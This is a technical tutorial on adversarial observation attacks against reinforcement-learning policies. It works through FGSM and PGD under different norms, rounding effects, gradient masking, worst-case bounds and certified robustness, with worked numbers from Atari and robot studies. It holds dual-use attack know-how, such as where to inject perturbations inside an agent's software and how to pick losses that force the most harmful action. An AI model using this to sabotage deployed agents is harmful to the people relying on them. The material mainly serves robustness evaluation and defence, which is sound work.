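Suppose that a policy's margin, the score of its preferred action minus the score of the next best, depends linearly on four inputs. At the current observation the margin is 0.3, and the weights are 2, −1, 0.5 and 0.1. After a perturbation it is

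m = 0.3 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ + 0.1δ₄

The action changes when m falls below zero, so the attacker now wants to lower m instead of raising it, which reverses every sign.

| Limit | Largest fall in the margin | Budget at which the margin reaches zero | Perturbation at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | 3.6ε | 0.083 | (−0.083, 0.083, −0.083, −0.083) |
| p = 2 | 2.29ε | 0.131 | (−0.114, 0.057, −0.029, −0.006) |
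| p = 1 | 2ε | 0.15 | (−0.15, 0, 0, 0) |

The second column lists the dual norms of the weights. For p = ∞, the dual norm is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.6, and 0.3 / 3.6 = 0.083.

The ∞-norm attack needs the smallest ε, but it changes the four inputs by 0.33 in total, more than twice as much as the 1-norm attack. It moves the fourth input as far as the first, although the fourth has only a twentieth as much influence. The 2-norm attack changes each input in proportion to its weight.

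If an attacker changed each input by 0.083 but chose each sign at random, only one of the 16 possible sign combinations, the one in the table, would bring the margin to zero.

### Why many inputs make small changes effective

With four inputs, the attacker had to change each of them by 8% of a unit. If the margin of the Atari agent, with its 28,224 inputs, were linear with weights of size 0.01, a change of 0.001 in each input would move it by

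0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224 = 0.28

Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the margin by only about 0.0017.

This calculation assumes that the weights stay the same size however many inputs there are. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct Goodfellow and colleagues on this point. A neuron with d inputs normally starts with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√d, which keeps its output in a reasonable range. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the number of inputs but halves the typical weight, so the attacker's influence only doubles. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this influence grows in proportion to √d for most common types of network before training. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training, although it was weaker when they penalised large gradients.

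When a policy has few inputs, the attacker has fewer small changes to add up. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested attacks on agents in two simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, with 8 inputs, and driving on a motorway, with 25. It used budgets up to 0.05 and averaged the return over the whole range. Under FGSM, a DQN landing the spacecraft kept 79% of its normal return, and a DQN driving on the motorway kept 97%. This damage was moderate, although the budgets were up to fifty times the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used on images, in different units. But the motorway agent lost less of its return despite having three times as many inputs, so other factors matter too. Wide margins in the policy, or a task where an occasional wrong action does little harm, can make up for a large number of inputs.

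### The loss and the softmax

In the absence of labelled correct actions, Huang and colleagues push the policy away from the action a* that it already prefers. Their loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all the probability on a*, which simplifies to

L = −log p(a*)

The loss is low when the policy assigns a high probability to a* and rises as that probability falls. Ahmed used the same loss in 2026. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, describes the loss as a way to avoid the need for labels.

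If a policy is poor, pushing it away from its preferred action may increase its return. In the spacecraft task, Mohan and colleagues attacked an agent that had trained poorly, and its return was 28% higher under FGSM than without an attack. They don't count this as robustness, because the perturbations acted like noise that occasionally improved a weak policy.

A DQN does not output action probabilities, and the derivative of its selected action is zero almost everywhere, so it would give FGSM no direction in which to change the observation. Huang and colleagues therefore applied a softmax to the Q-values.

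For the Q-values used as an example earlier, 2.1 for "up", 2.0 for "stay" and 0.4 for "down", the softmax gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.43 and 0.09. The input gradient of the loss is then

∇ₒL = −0.52 ∇ₒQ(up) + 0.43 ∇ₒQ(stay) + 0.09 ∇ₒQ(down)

A step in this direction mainly lowers the value of "up" and raises the value of the next-best action. The three coefficients add up to zero, so a change that shifted all the Q-values equally would not affect the loss or the agent's choice. With only two actions, the gradient points exactly opposite to the gradient of the margin, and FGSM produces the same perturbation as in the linear example.

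If the preferred action's logit is much higher than the others, its softmax probability is close to 1 and the gradient is tiny. FGSM still works because it uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, unless those entries are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

Robot policies with continuous controls can have a different kind of zero gradient. A natural loss for them is the squared difference between the controls the policy outputs for the perturbed observation and those it outputs for the clean one. At the clean observation this loss is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and a one-step attack that starts there leaves the observation unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem and add random noise to the search so that it leaves the starting point. The cross-entropy loss avoids the problem because it compares the policy with one that puts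 all its probability on a single action, and a policy with several possible actions always differs from that a little.

### The 2017 experiment

Huang and colleagues tested the one-step attack on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one policy that qualified.

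They then attacked these policies with full knowledge of the weights, using all three norms and several budgets, and computed a new perturbation of the whole four-frame stack at each step. The attacks worked in every game and against every training algorithm. In many cases, an ∞-norm attack with ε = 0.001 cut the average return by half or more. Agents trained with DQN were the most sensitive, particularly to ∞-norm attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

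At the same nominal ε, the 1-norm attack did the most damage. It changed only a few pixels, but by large amounts, and in Pong it produced the fake ball below the real one. Much of the difference comes from how Huang and colleagues set the budgets, so the result doesn't by itself show that policies are especially sensitive to a few large changes. They gave each attack the budget that a change of ε in every input would need under its own norm, which is ε for p = ∞, ε√d for p = 2 and εd for p = 1. With d = 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the budgets are 0.001, 0.168 and 28.2.

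With these budgets, the 1-norm attacker can make every change the others can. Any perturbation whose entries are at most ε in size has a length of at most ε√d, and any perturbation of that length has entries whose sizes add up to at most εd. In the two-input picture, the square now lies inside the disc and the disc inside the diamond. On any policy, a perfect 1-norm attacker would therefore do at least as well as a perfect ∞-norm attacker. A budget of 28.2 lets the 1-norm attacker turn 28 entries of the stack from black to white, while the ∞-norm attacker may not change even one entry that much.

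The example with four weights shows how large this built-in advantage can be. With ε = 0.05, the matched budgets are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the margin falls by 0.18, 0.23 and 0.4. Only the 1-norm attack overcomes the margin of 0.3. If the four weights had been equal, all three attacks would have lowered the margin by the same amount. The advantage depends on how unevenly influence is spread over the inputs, so the experiment still shows that a small number of pixels had far more influence on the policies than the rest.

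Matching budgets this way is reasonable because it keeps the ratio of the image's strength to the perturbation's strength constant across norms and image sizes, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show for the same scaling. Other choices can reverse the ranking. Mohan and colleagues tested an attack that changes only the two most influential inputs at a time, but under the same limit per input as FGSM. This attack was weaker, leaving the DQN that lands the spacecraft with 92% of its return, against 79% under FGSM. Whether it is better to change a few inputs or all of them therefore depends on the limits the experimenter sets for each attack.

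Later researchers mostly used the ∞-norm, often with larger limits. Zhang and colleagues used ε = 1/255 on Atari, about four times the 0.001 of 2017, and trained agents that kept much higher returns under attack in most of their games. Training on perturbed observations, the usual defense, mostly failed in their tests. The one-step attack is still used as a quick test in 2026, but its results need careful interpretation. Ahmed reports that an undefended policy's success rate fell from 95.8% to 2.5% in the worst of 21 test settings, and attributes this to a single gradient step with ε = 0.20. Yet a ten-step attack with the same limit, repeated from five starting points, left the success rate at 72.5%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the higher one is probably a better guide to how much gradient attacks can harm this policy at that limit.

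### What rounding does to small perturbations

On a scale from 0 to 1, the grey levels of an 8-bit image are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. If a clean pixel sits on one of these levels, rounding to the nearest level removes any change smaller than half a step, or about 0.002. The perturbations of 0.001 that halved the returns in 2017 are well below this. Huang and colleagues note that the attacked inputs are identical to the originals after conversion to 8-bit images.

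An attacker therefore has to insert such a perturbation inside the agent's computer, after the software has converted the image to fractional numbers and before the network processes it. Tampering with the camera, the video cable or a stored image won't work, because these carry only whole numbers. An attacker at the screen has slightly finer control if the image is in colour. The Atari preprocessing gives blue a weight of only 0.114, so raising a pixel's blue value by one level raises its grey value by only about a tenth of a level. This helps only if the software keeps the fraction.

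Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than the precision of its input, since a sensor would have discarded them. By that standard, the results at ε = 0.001 are strong evidence that the networks had learned something wrong.

Rounding has been a wider problem in research on image classifiers. Bu and colleagues ran 20 published attack tools and converted the resulting pixel values to whole numbers. Fourteen of the tools then succeeded less often, and the success rate of one well-known attack with a 2-norm limit fell from 100% to 10%. FGSM was hardly affected, because it changes every pixel by exactly ε. Its success rate dropped by 0.03 percentage points with ε = 0.3, or 76.5 grey levels, and did not drop with ε = 76/255. An attacker using FGSM can therefore avoid the loss by setting ε to a whole number of grey levels, as Zhang and colleagues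 did with 1/255.

The same reasoning applies to the three versions of the attack on policies. The 1-norm version turns pixels fully black or white, and rounding leaves these values unchanged. The 2-norm version changes each pixel by a different amount, and at a budget matched to ε = 0.001, most of the changes are so small that rounding removes them. If the attacker can alter only the image file, the 1-norm attack may be the only one of the three that still works at this budget, and the policy's sensitivity to tiny changes no longer matters.

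If a policy doesn't read pixels directly, an attacker can perturb the inputs it does read. Fan and colleagues attacked a small wheeled robot whose camera image first passes through an encoder, a network that compresses it to 128 numbers. They added the perturbation to these numbers and to the measured speed and turning rate. The encoder's output isn't rounded to grey levels, but the attacker needs control of the robot's perception software to change it. They did not try to produce the same effect through the camera.

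### What a norm leaves out

Researchers originally limited the norm so that a person would not notice the perturbation, but the norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel changes many of its values by large amounts, but hardly anyone would notice. A faint regular pattern on a plain background can have a small norm and still be noticeable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that finding a norm that matches human perception is a research project of its own.

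A norm also doesn't account for what a change means in the game. Erasing the ball in Pong changes only a few pixels, so the change is small under the 1-norm, even though it removes what the player most needs to know about. Under the ∞-norm, the same change is nearly as large as a change can be, because some pixels go from bright to dark.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, show both problems in one image from a driving simulator. They perturbed a view of a pedestrian crossing with an ∞-norm budget of 15/255, fifteen times the budget Zhang and colleagues used on Atari. The noise was so visible that it would have made a person checking the camera feed suspicious. Yet the pedestrians appeared in the same places, and a denoising program could recover the scene. Sun and colleagues argue that recent defences have done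 well against norm-limited attacks, even at large budgets, because the attacks rarely change what the picture shows.

Their own attack drops the norm limit. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a clean-looking view of the crossing without the pedestrians. Instead of limiting the norm, they propose that the false image should be realistic, meaning close to something the simulator could produce, and should show a different situation from the true one. It should also follow plausibly from the images the agent has just received, since a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames could reveal the attack. The attack cut the agents' rewards by more than half in several environments and defeated all the defences that Sun and colleagues tested.

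These conditions are much harder to check than a norm. The set of images that a simulator could produce is unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate realism with another neural network, which may be wrong. With a norm limit, anyone can verify that no pixel has changed by more than 1/255. The norm limit also gives the allowed set a simple shape, which makes the formulas for the one-step attack possible and allows Zhang and colleagues to prove for some observations that no perturbation within the budget changes the action.

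Nobody looks at readings such as joint angles, so a budget for them can't be based on visibility and usually represents the size of a plausible sensor error instead. Ahmed justifies the ∞-norm in this way, but the argument fits the grid robots badly. A sensor that wrongly reports an obstacle changes a 0 to a 1, which is five times the largest change that a budget of 0.20 allows. A perturbation within the budget produces a value such as 0.2, which no working sensor would report and which a program could detect by checking whether every entry is 0 or 1.

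## Many small steps, and what a failed search shows

The one-step attack computes a single gradient at the clean observation and moves the full distance ε. This works well if the loss is nearly linear over that distance. If the loss curves, taking short steps and computing a new gradient at each one works better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to do this.

When even PGD fails to change a policy's action, the policy may be robust, or the search may have missed a perturbation that would change it. Telling the two apart takes further checks, and sometimes a proof.

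### Projected gradient descent

PGD keeps the same target y throughout, normally the action that the policy prefers on the clean observation. The attacker then works through a short loop:

1. Start with δ = 0, or draw every entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient g = ∇ₒL(θ, o + δ, y) at the current perturbed observation.
3. Add a step of size α to δ. For p = ∞ the step is α · sign(g), and for p = 2 it is α · g / ‖g‖₂.
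4. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation that the budget allows.
5. Clip o + δ to values that the sensor or software could produce.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after K steps or as soon as the action changes.

Stopping at the first change of action is enough against an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. If the policy samples its actions at random, further steps can still lower the probability of the good action.

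The projection depends on the norm. For p = ∞ each entry has its own limit, so any entry above ε becomes ε and any entry below −ε becomes −ε. For p = 2 the limit applies to the length of δ as a whole. If δ is longer than ε, the attacker multiplies it by ε / ‖δ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction. For example, take ε = 0.1 and δ = (0.12, −0.05), whose length is 0.13. The ∞-norm projection gives (0.1, −0.05), and the 2-norm projection gives (0.092, −0.038). Clipping afterwards cannot break either limit, because it only moves entries back towards their clean values. Mohan and colleagues' software library uses the ∞-norm for policies that choose from a list of actions and the 2-norm for continuous controls.

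On Atari, Zhang and colleagues used K = 10 and α = ε/10, starting from the clean observation. Ten steps of this size cannot leave the allowed set, so the projection changes nothing. But an entry reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. In the main evaluation of the grid robots, Ahmed used ten steps of 2ε/10 from one random start. Together, these steps can move an entry from one end of its range to the other.

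Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For an episode of 1,000 decisions, the one-step attack needs 1,000 backward passes and ten-step PGD needs 10,000. Repeating PGD from ten starting points raises the PGD total to 100,000.

### A search that stops too early

Suppose a policy has a single input, with a clean value of x = 0 and a budget of ε = 0.1. The table gives the policy's margin at five points, and the margin is linear between neighboring points.

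| x | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.125 | −0.025 |

The margin falls below zero at about x = 0.092, so the budget does allow a perturbation that changes the action. At x = 0, however, the margin has a slope of 0.5, so a gradient attack moves left to lower it. The one-step attack jumps to x = −0.1, where the margin is 0.125, higher than at x = 0. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches x = −0.05 after five steps. The margin there is 0.075 and rises on both sides, so further steps only go back and forth around this point, even if PGD runs for 500 steps.

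Starting PGD to the right of x = 0.05 would work instead, because the slope there is −3 and PGD moves right until the action changes. This region is a quarter of the allowed interval, so a start drawn uniformly at random succeeds 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten random starts succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

If each start succeeds with probability q, at least one of n starts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1%, ten restarts find the perturbation less than 10% of the time, and an attacker needs about 300 for a 95% chance. Nobody knows q in advance, so ten failed restarts are evidence only against perturbations that are easy to reach.

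With one input, the attacker doesn't need gradients. The harmful region covers about 4% of the interval, so at least one of a hundred random guesses would land in it about 99% of the time, and making those guesses takes no more compute than ten runs of PGD. With thousands of inputs, random changes mostly cancel out, so guessing is no longer practical.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

Several other gradient attacks are commonly used to test neural networks. They differ in how they use the gradient and in whether they work within a fixed budget.

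Like PGD, the momentum method works with a fixed budget. It keeps a running total of past gradients, v ← μv + g / ‖g‖₁, and steps in the direction sign(v). The factor μ, often set to 1, controls how much weight past gradients get. The running total smooths out gradients that change erratically from step to step, and it can carry the search through a shallow dip. In the one-input example, it would carry the search past x = −0.05 to −0.1, which is still on the wrong side.

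DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the action. It treats the margin m as a straight line and calculates where that line reaches zero. With two actions and the 2-norm, the step is

δ = −m ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂²

For the linear policy with four inputs in the previous section, this step ends exactly on the boundary, at a distance of 0.131. A nonlinear policy usually needs several steps, each with a new gradient. In the one-input example, the first step would lead to x = −0.2, which is twice the budget and again on the wrong side.

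The Carlini–Wagner attack, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced, also seeks a small change. In its simplest form, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(o + δ), 0)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pushes the margin down to zero. The attacker tries different values of c to find the smallest one that still changes the action. This can take thousands of gradient steps for a single image, so attacking every frame of an episode this way takes a lot of computation.

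A fixed-budget attack shows on how many observations the attacker can change the policy's action at a given ε. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner give, for each observation, the length of a perturbation that changes the action, though a shorter one may exist. If they find a perturbation of length 0.08, a budget of 0.1 is enough to change the action, but if the shortest one they find has length 0.12, a budget of 0.1 might still be enough.

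### Gradients that mislead the attacker

PGD can also miss harmful perturbations because the gradient is zero or has no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on it. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

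Gradient masking can happen without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For one image, the two output scores were 49.2 and −48.6. Softmax turns this difference into a probability of less than 10⁻⁴² for the second class, which the computer rounded to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the target. Here that was (1, 0) − (1, 0), so the gradient was exactly zero, and backpropagation made it zero at the input too. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

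For one of these networks, the gradient at the first step was zero on all 1,000 test images. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size left the network's accuracy at 100%, even with ε = 255/255, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other. Mahmood and colleagues then replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two scores before the softmax. Accuracy fell to 50% at ε = 64/255 and to zero at 255/255.

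The same thing could happen to a policy, since attacks on a DQN normally pass the Q-values through a softmax. Agents trained on rewards of at most 1 are unlikely to have Q-values that differ by nearly a hundred, but agents trained without that limit could if the game awards hundreds of points at a time.

Preprocessing causes a related problem. Rounding a pixel to a whole grey level has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so differentiating through it gives an attacker no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues keep the rounding in the forward pass but treat it as the identity function in the backward pass. An attacker who perturbs the image after preprocessing avoids this problem but needs access to the agent's software.

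Several checks can expose a misleading gradient:

- Inspect the gradient itself. Mahmood's team recorded its largest absolute entry at each step and counted how often this was exactly zero.
- Raise the budget until the attacker can replace the whole observation. If the attack still fails, the search is at fault, unless the policy ignores its input.
- Test several budgets. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a perfect attack can never do worse with it. One of the ballot networks had an accuracy of 17% at ε = 4/255 and 65% at 16/255, which exposed the attack as faulty.
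- Replace the gradient with random noise. If the attack does equally well, the gradient contained nothing useful.
- Add steps and restarts, and compare the result with the one-step attack. A ten-step attack that does less damage than a single step is probably missing something.

*Keep It Real* (2025) applies the noise test to defences that try to remove the perturbation by compressing and restoring an image before classifying it. Under 400 steps of PGD with a large budget, all the defended models failed except one. Replacing the gradient of that model's compressor with random noise gave about the same results, so the model's apparent robustness came from masking.

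The comparison with the one-step attack also bears on the conflicting success rates of Ahmed's grid robots. If a single gradient step lowered the success rate to 2.5%, the ten-step search that left it at 72.5% was weak. But the 2.5% may have come from a setting that wasn't a gradient attack, since only ten of the 21 were. The others simulated sensor noise, corrupted random entries or removed channels of the observation. Without the channel that marks the direction of the goal, for example, a robot might not find the goal.

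### The worst case lies between two bounds

For a policy, the quantity of interest is the worst-case return, the lowest average return that any sequence of allowed perturbations can cause:

R_worst = min E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over all δ₁, …, δ_T with ‖δₜ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, point out that computing the worst case exactly is impractical. Finding the worst perturbations is already hard at a single time step, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with episode length.

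Any attack that somebody has actually run gives an upper bound. If the average return under PGD is 500, the worst case is 500 or lower, apart from the sampling error of averaging over a limited number of episodes. A certificate, which is a proof about all allowed perturbations, gives a lower bound:

certified return ≤ R_worst ≤ return under any attack found

A failed attack leaves the upper bound high and provides no lower bound.

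Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound a long way. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, attacked ordinary policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a budget of 0.075. The policies had a return of 3,081 without an attack and 2,923 under random perturbations, so they would have seemed almost immune from the random test alone. An attack that tries to change the action as much as possible reduced the return to 1,763, and one that uses a specially trained critic reduced it to 756. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning reduced it to 79.

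No single attack was strongest on every task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the attacker that did best on Hopper reduced the return only to −1,398, while a different learned attacker reduced it to −3,107. The lowest return across all the attacks is therefore the sensible figure to report.

An attack can also change many of a policy's actions and still help the victim. PGD with the cross-entropy loss optimizes only for changing the action, and the new action may be better. Oikarinen and colleagues found that one of their agents for Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, scored 33.2 without an attack and 33.4 under PGD at 3/255. Li and Lv's team found a much larger effect in Hopper policies that they had trained against an adversary, whose return rose from 2,101 without an attack to 3,156 under an attack guided by a critic. A return of 3,156 is useless as an upper bound on the worst-case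 return, because the policies already get only 2,101 without an attack.

### A certificate for a tiny network

The simplest certificates follow a whole range of inputs through the network instead of a single observation. A network with two hidden units reproduces the margin of the one-input example:

h₁ = max(x − 0.05, 0)

h₂ = max(−x − 0.05, 0)

m = 0.1 + 0.5x − 3.5h₁ + 1.5h₂

With ε = 0.06, x lies between −0.06 and 0.06, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 0.01. Interval bounds combine the worst end of each range, so the margin is at least 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.06 − 3.5 × 0.01 + 0 = 0.035. This is positive, so no perturbation within this budget can change the action.

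With ε = 0.08, the same calculation gives −0.045 and proves nothing, although the true lowest margin is 0.035. The result is too low because the interval method uses x = −0.08 in one term and x = 0.08 in another.

Linear bounds keep track of x. Between −0.08 and 0.08, h₁ never rises above the straight line 0.1875x + 0.015, which joins its values at the two ends. Since h₂ is never negative,

m ≥ 0.1 + 0.5x − 3.5(0.1875x + 0.015) ≈ 0.0475 − 0.156x

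The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0.08, where it equals 0.035. The action is safe after all.

| Budget ε | Interval bound on the margin | Linear bound | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| 0.08 | −0.045 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | −0.125 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

A policy with more actions needs one such bound for each alternative to the preferred action, and all of them must be positive. In a deep network, the looseness of the bounds at each layer carries over into the next. According to Zhang and colleagues, interval bounds need only about twice the computation of a forward pass but are very loose, while the tightest methods can be orders of magnitude slower. Zhang and colleagues used a compromise between interval and linear bounds that takes a few times as long as a forward pass.

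In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) avoid this calculation by designing a network in which changing every input by at most ε changes each action's score by at most ε. The highest score can therefore fall by at most ε while the second-highest rises by at most ε, so a gap of more than 2ε between them guarantees that the action stays the same. The network's output gives this gap directly.

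Another method uses random noise. Ahmed adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to an observation 500 times and counts how often the policy picks the same action. He then uses a theorem by Cohen and colleagues to convert this count into a 2-norm radius within which the most frequent action cannot change. Even if all 500 samples agree, the radius is only about 0.22 at Ahmed's chosen confidence level. An ∞-norm attack with ε = 0.20 on the robots' 75 inputs can have a 2-norm of up to 1.73, so the certificates cover only a small part of the perturbations in Ahmed's tests.

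### DQN agents at one grey level

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared attacks and certificates on four Atari games, with a budget of ε = 1/255, or one grey level per pixel. The agents received a single frame instead of a stack, so the attacker did not need access to stored frames. Each cell in the table shows the average score without an attack and then under ten-step PGD. The standard agent's RoadRunner scores come from a retest by Oikarinen and colleagues.

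| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 | 43,390 → 0 |
| On perturbed observations | 10 → −21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 | 22,944 → 14 |
| With a penalty computed by PGD | 21 → 21 | 34 → 24 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 34,032 → 20,402 |
| With a penalty computed from bounds | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 44,638 → 44,732 |

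The standard agent went from winning every point in Pong to losing every point. The second row shows the results of attacking the agent during half of its training frames, which is the obvious defence. This training gave no protection and lowered the scores achieved without an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of training is often unstable, because the agent has to learn the game while the attack disrupts its play. The effect was worse for Hopper policies, whose return without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174 when the attacker was active in half of the training steps, and to 6 when it was active in all of them.

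The agents in the last two rows were trained with a penalty for observations at which some allowed perturbation could raise another action's Q-value above that of the preferred one. PGD only estimates this danger and may underestimate it, while the bounds never underestimate it. The share of actions that Zhang and colleagues could certify reflects this difference. It was zero for the first three kinds of agent in every game. For the agents trained with bounds, it was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

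In Pong, these figures show the worst case for two of the agents. The attack on the standard agent reduced its score to −21, the lowest possible. The agent trained with bounds has a certificate for every action in the test games, so its score of 21 is guaranteed in those games. The agent trained with PGD also scored 21 under attack, but none of its actions were certified, so a stronger attack might still lower its score.

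Zhang and colleagues also ran 50-step PGD attacks on the agents trained with bounds. The scores were no lower than with ten steps, apart from a negligible difference in RoadRunner. In Pong and Freeway, the certificates had already ruled out any change. In RoadRunner, the certificates covered fewer than half of the actions, and the attacks are weaker evidence because every search started from the clean observation. As in the one-input example, extra steps don't help if the search needs a different starting point.

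The budget is a whole grey level, but PGD moves in steps of a tenth of a level, so it can leave a pixel at a fractional value that rounding would change. The results therefore apply to an attacker inside the agent's software.

In more recent work, training for robustness can still lower a policy's return when there is no attack. When Li, Lv and colleagues trained robot policies against the strongest adversary they could find, the worst return under attack on Ant improved from −3,107 to 1,648, but the return without an attack fell by 32% to 72% across four robots. They argue that a single policy could in theory be best both with and without an attack, but that strong adversaries create many mediocre solutions in which training gets stuck. Varying the adversary's strength during training gave better results in their experiments.

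### From certified actions to a certified return

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacker cannot change the agent's actions, the states it passes through or the rewards it collects. Zhang and colleagues used this to guarantee the scores of their Pong games, but only for the starting conditions they tested, because nobody can check every possible start.

If even one action is uncertified, a tester looking for the worst case has to try each action the attacker might cause and follow the game from there. With n uncertified decisions and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ episodes to simulate. In an episode of 1,000 decisions, the 98.4% rate in BankHeist would leave 16 uncertified decisions, or 65,536 episodes if each decision has two possible actions. The 47.5% rate in RoadRunner would leave 525 uncertified decisions and about 10¹⁵⁸ episodes. In practice there would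 be more, because every changed action leads to new states with uncertified actions of their own.

For robots with continuous controls, a certificate can bound how far the controls move, for instance to 0.02 at each joint, but not how much reward the robot loses as a result. That loss depends on the physics of the task, which is usually too complex for a proof.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed an estimate that needs less computation, for agents that choose from a list of actions. At each step, they use interval bounds to find all the actions the attacker might be able to cause. They then take the one the agent scores lowest and continue from there, which requires only one episode. In a small test on Freeway, the estimate agreed with an exhaustive search at three of five budgets and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. It isn't a certificate, because the action with the lowest score at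 one step may not lead to the worst return. It can also be too pessimistic, because loose bounds may include actions that no real perturbation can cause.

The greedy estimate is still a useful warning. An ordinary Pong agent trained with A3C kept its perfect score of 21 under ten-step PGD at both 1/255 and 3/255, while the greedy estimate at 1/255 was −21. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the agent's resistance partly to layers that keep only the largest value in each small patch of the image and to the randomness in its training. Their explanation may be right, but the true worst case could be anywhere between −21 and 21. A RoadRunner agent scored 44,300 under PGD and zero on the greedy estimate, so its true worst case could also be anywhere between the two.

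Adding noise to the observations makes it possible to certify a return directly. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, build on earlier methods of this kind. The policy acts on o + δ + Δ, where Δ is random noise with standard deviation σ. If δ is small compared with σ, the noisy observations are statistically almost the same with and without the attack. For a perturbation of size ε, the two distributions differ by at most

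2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average return can then fall by no more than this fraction of the range between the lowest and highest possible returns. With ε = σ the fraction is 0.38, which still leaves a meaningful guarantee. With ε = 4σ it is 0.95, and the guarantee is nearly worthless.

This ε is a budget for the whole episode, unlike the per-step budgets in the Atari tests. Under the 2-norm, an attacker who spreads a total budget of 1 evenly over 400 steps can use only 0.05 at each step. The certificate also applies only to the noisy policy, which may play worse than the original. It has a 1% chance of being wrong because it relies on a sample of episodes.

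Li, Panda and Xiang tested the method on a simulated spacecraft landing, a pole-balancing task and a machine that wears out. Policies trained to avoid risk, which accept a lower average return in exchange for less variation, generally had higher certified returns, especially at larger budgets. In the machine task, this is because a cautious policy makes repairs early, when a small error in the reported wear is less likely to change the decision. When the training penalised risk too heavily, the policy made so many unnecessary repairs that the certified return fell again.

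## Choosing what the perturbation should achieve

Suppose a DQN assigns Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 1 to its three actions. An attacker who makes the agent take the second action instead of the first lowers its expected return by 0.1. Forcing the third action lowers it by 9. Both attacks can use the same gradient search with the same budget, and differ only in their loss function.

The more harmful action is usually harder to reach. If a budget of ε lets the attacker narrow the gap between the first action and either of the others by up to 50ε, the second action overtakes the first just above ε = 0.002, but the third cannot overtake it below ε = 0.18. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker who aims only for the third action may leave the policy's action unchanged, while one who accepts any change gets the second action, which does almost no harm.

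### Losses for a list of actions

Most attacks on policies that choose from a list of actions use one of three losses. In these losses, p(a | o) is the softmax probability the policy gives to action a for observation o.

- Untargeted, as in the attack of Huang and colleagues: maximise −log p(a* | o + δ), which pushes the policy away from its preferred action a*.
- Targeted: minimise −log p(aₜ | o + δ), where aₜ is an action the attacker has chosen. This pulls the policy towards aₜ.
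- Worst-action: minimise −log p(a_w | o + δ), where a_w is the action with the lowest Q-value on the clean observation.

For the Q-values above, the softmax probabilities are 0.525, 0.475 and 0.00006. The untargeted attack starts in the direction

−0.475 ∇Q₁ + 0.475 ∇Q₂ + 0.00006 ∇Q₃

and the worst-action attack in the direction

−0.525 ∇Q₁ − 0.475 ∇Q₂ + 1.000 ∇Q₃

The untargeted attack practically ignores the third action and pushes the policy towards the swap that harms the agent least. The worst-action attack makes both good actions less likely and the bad one more likely.

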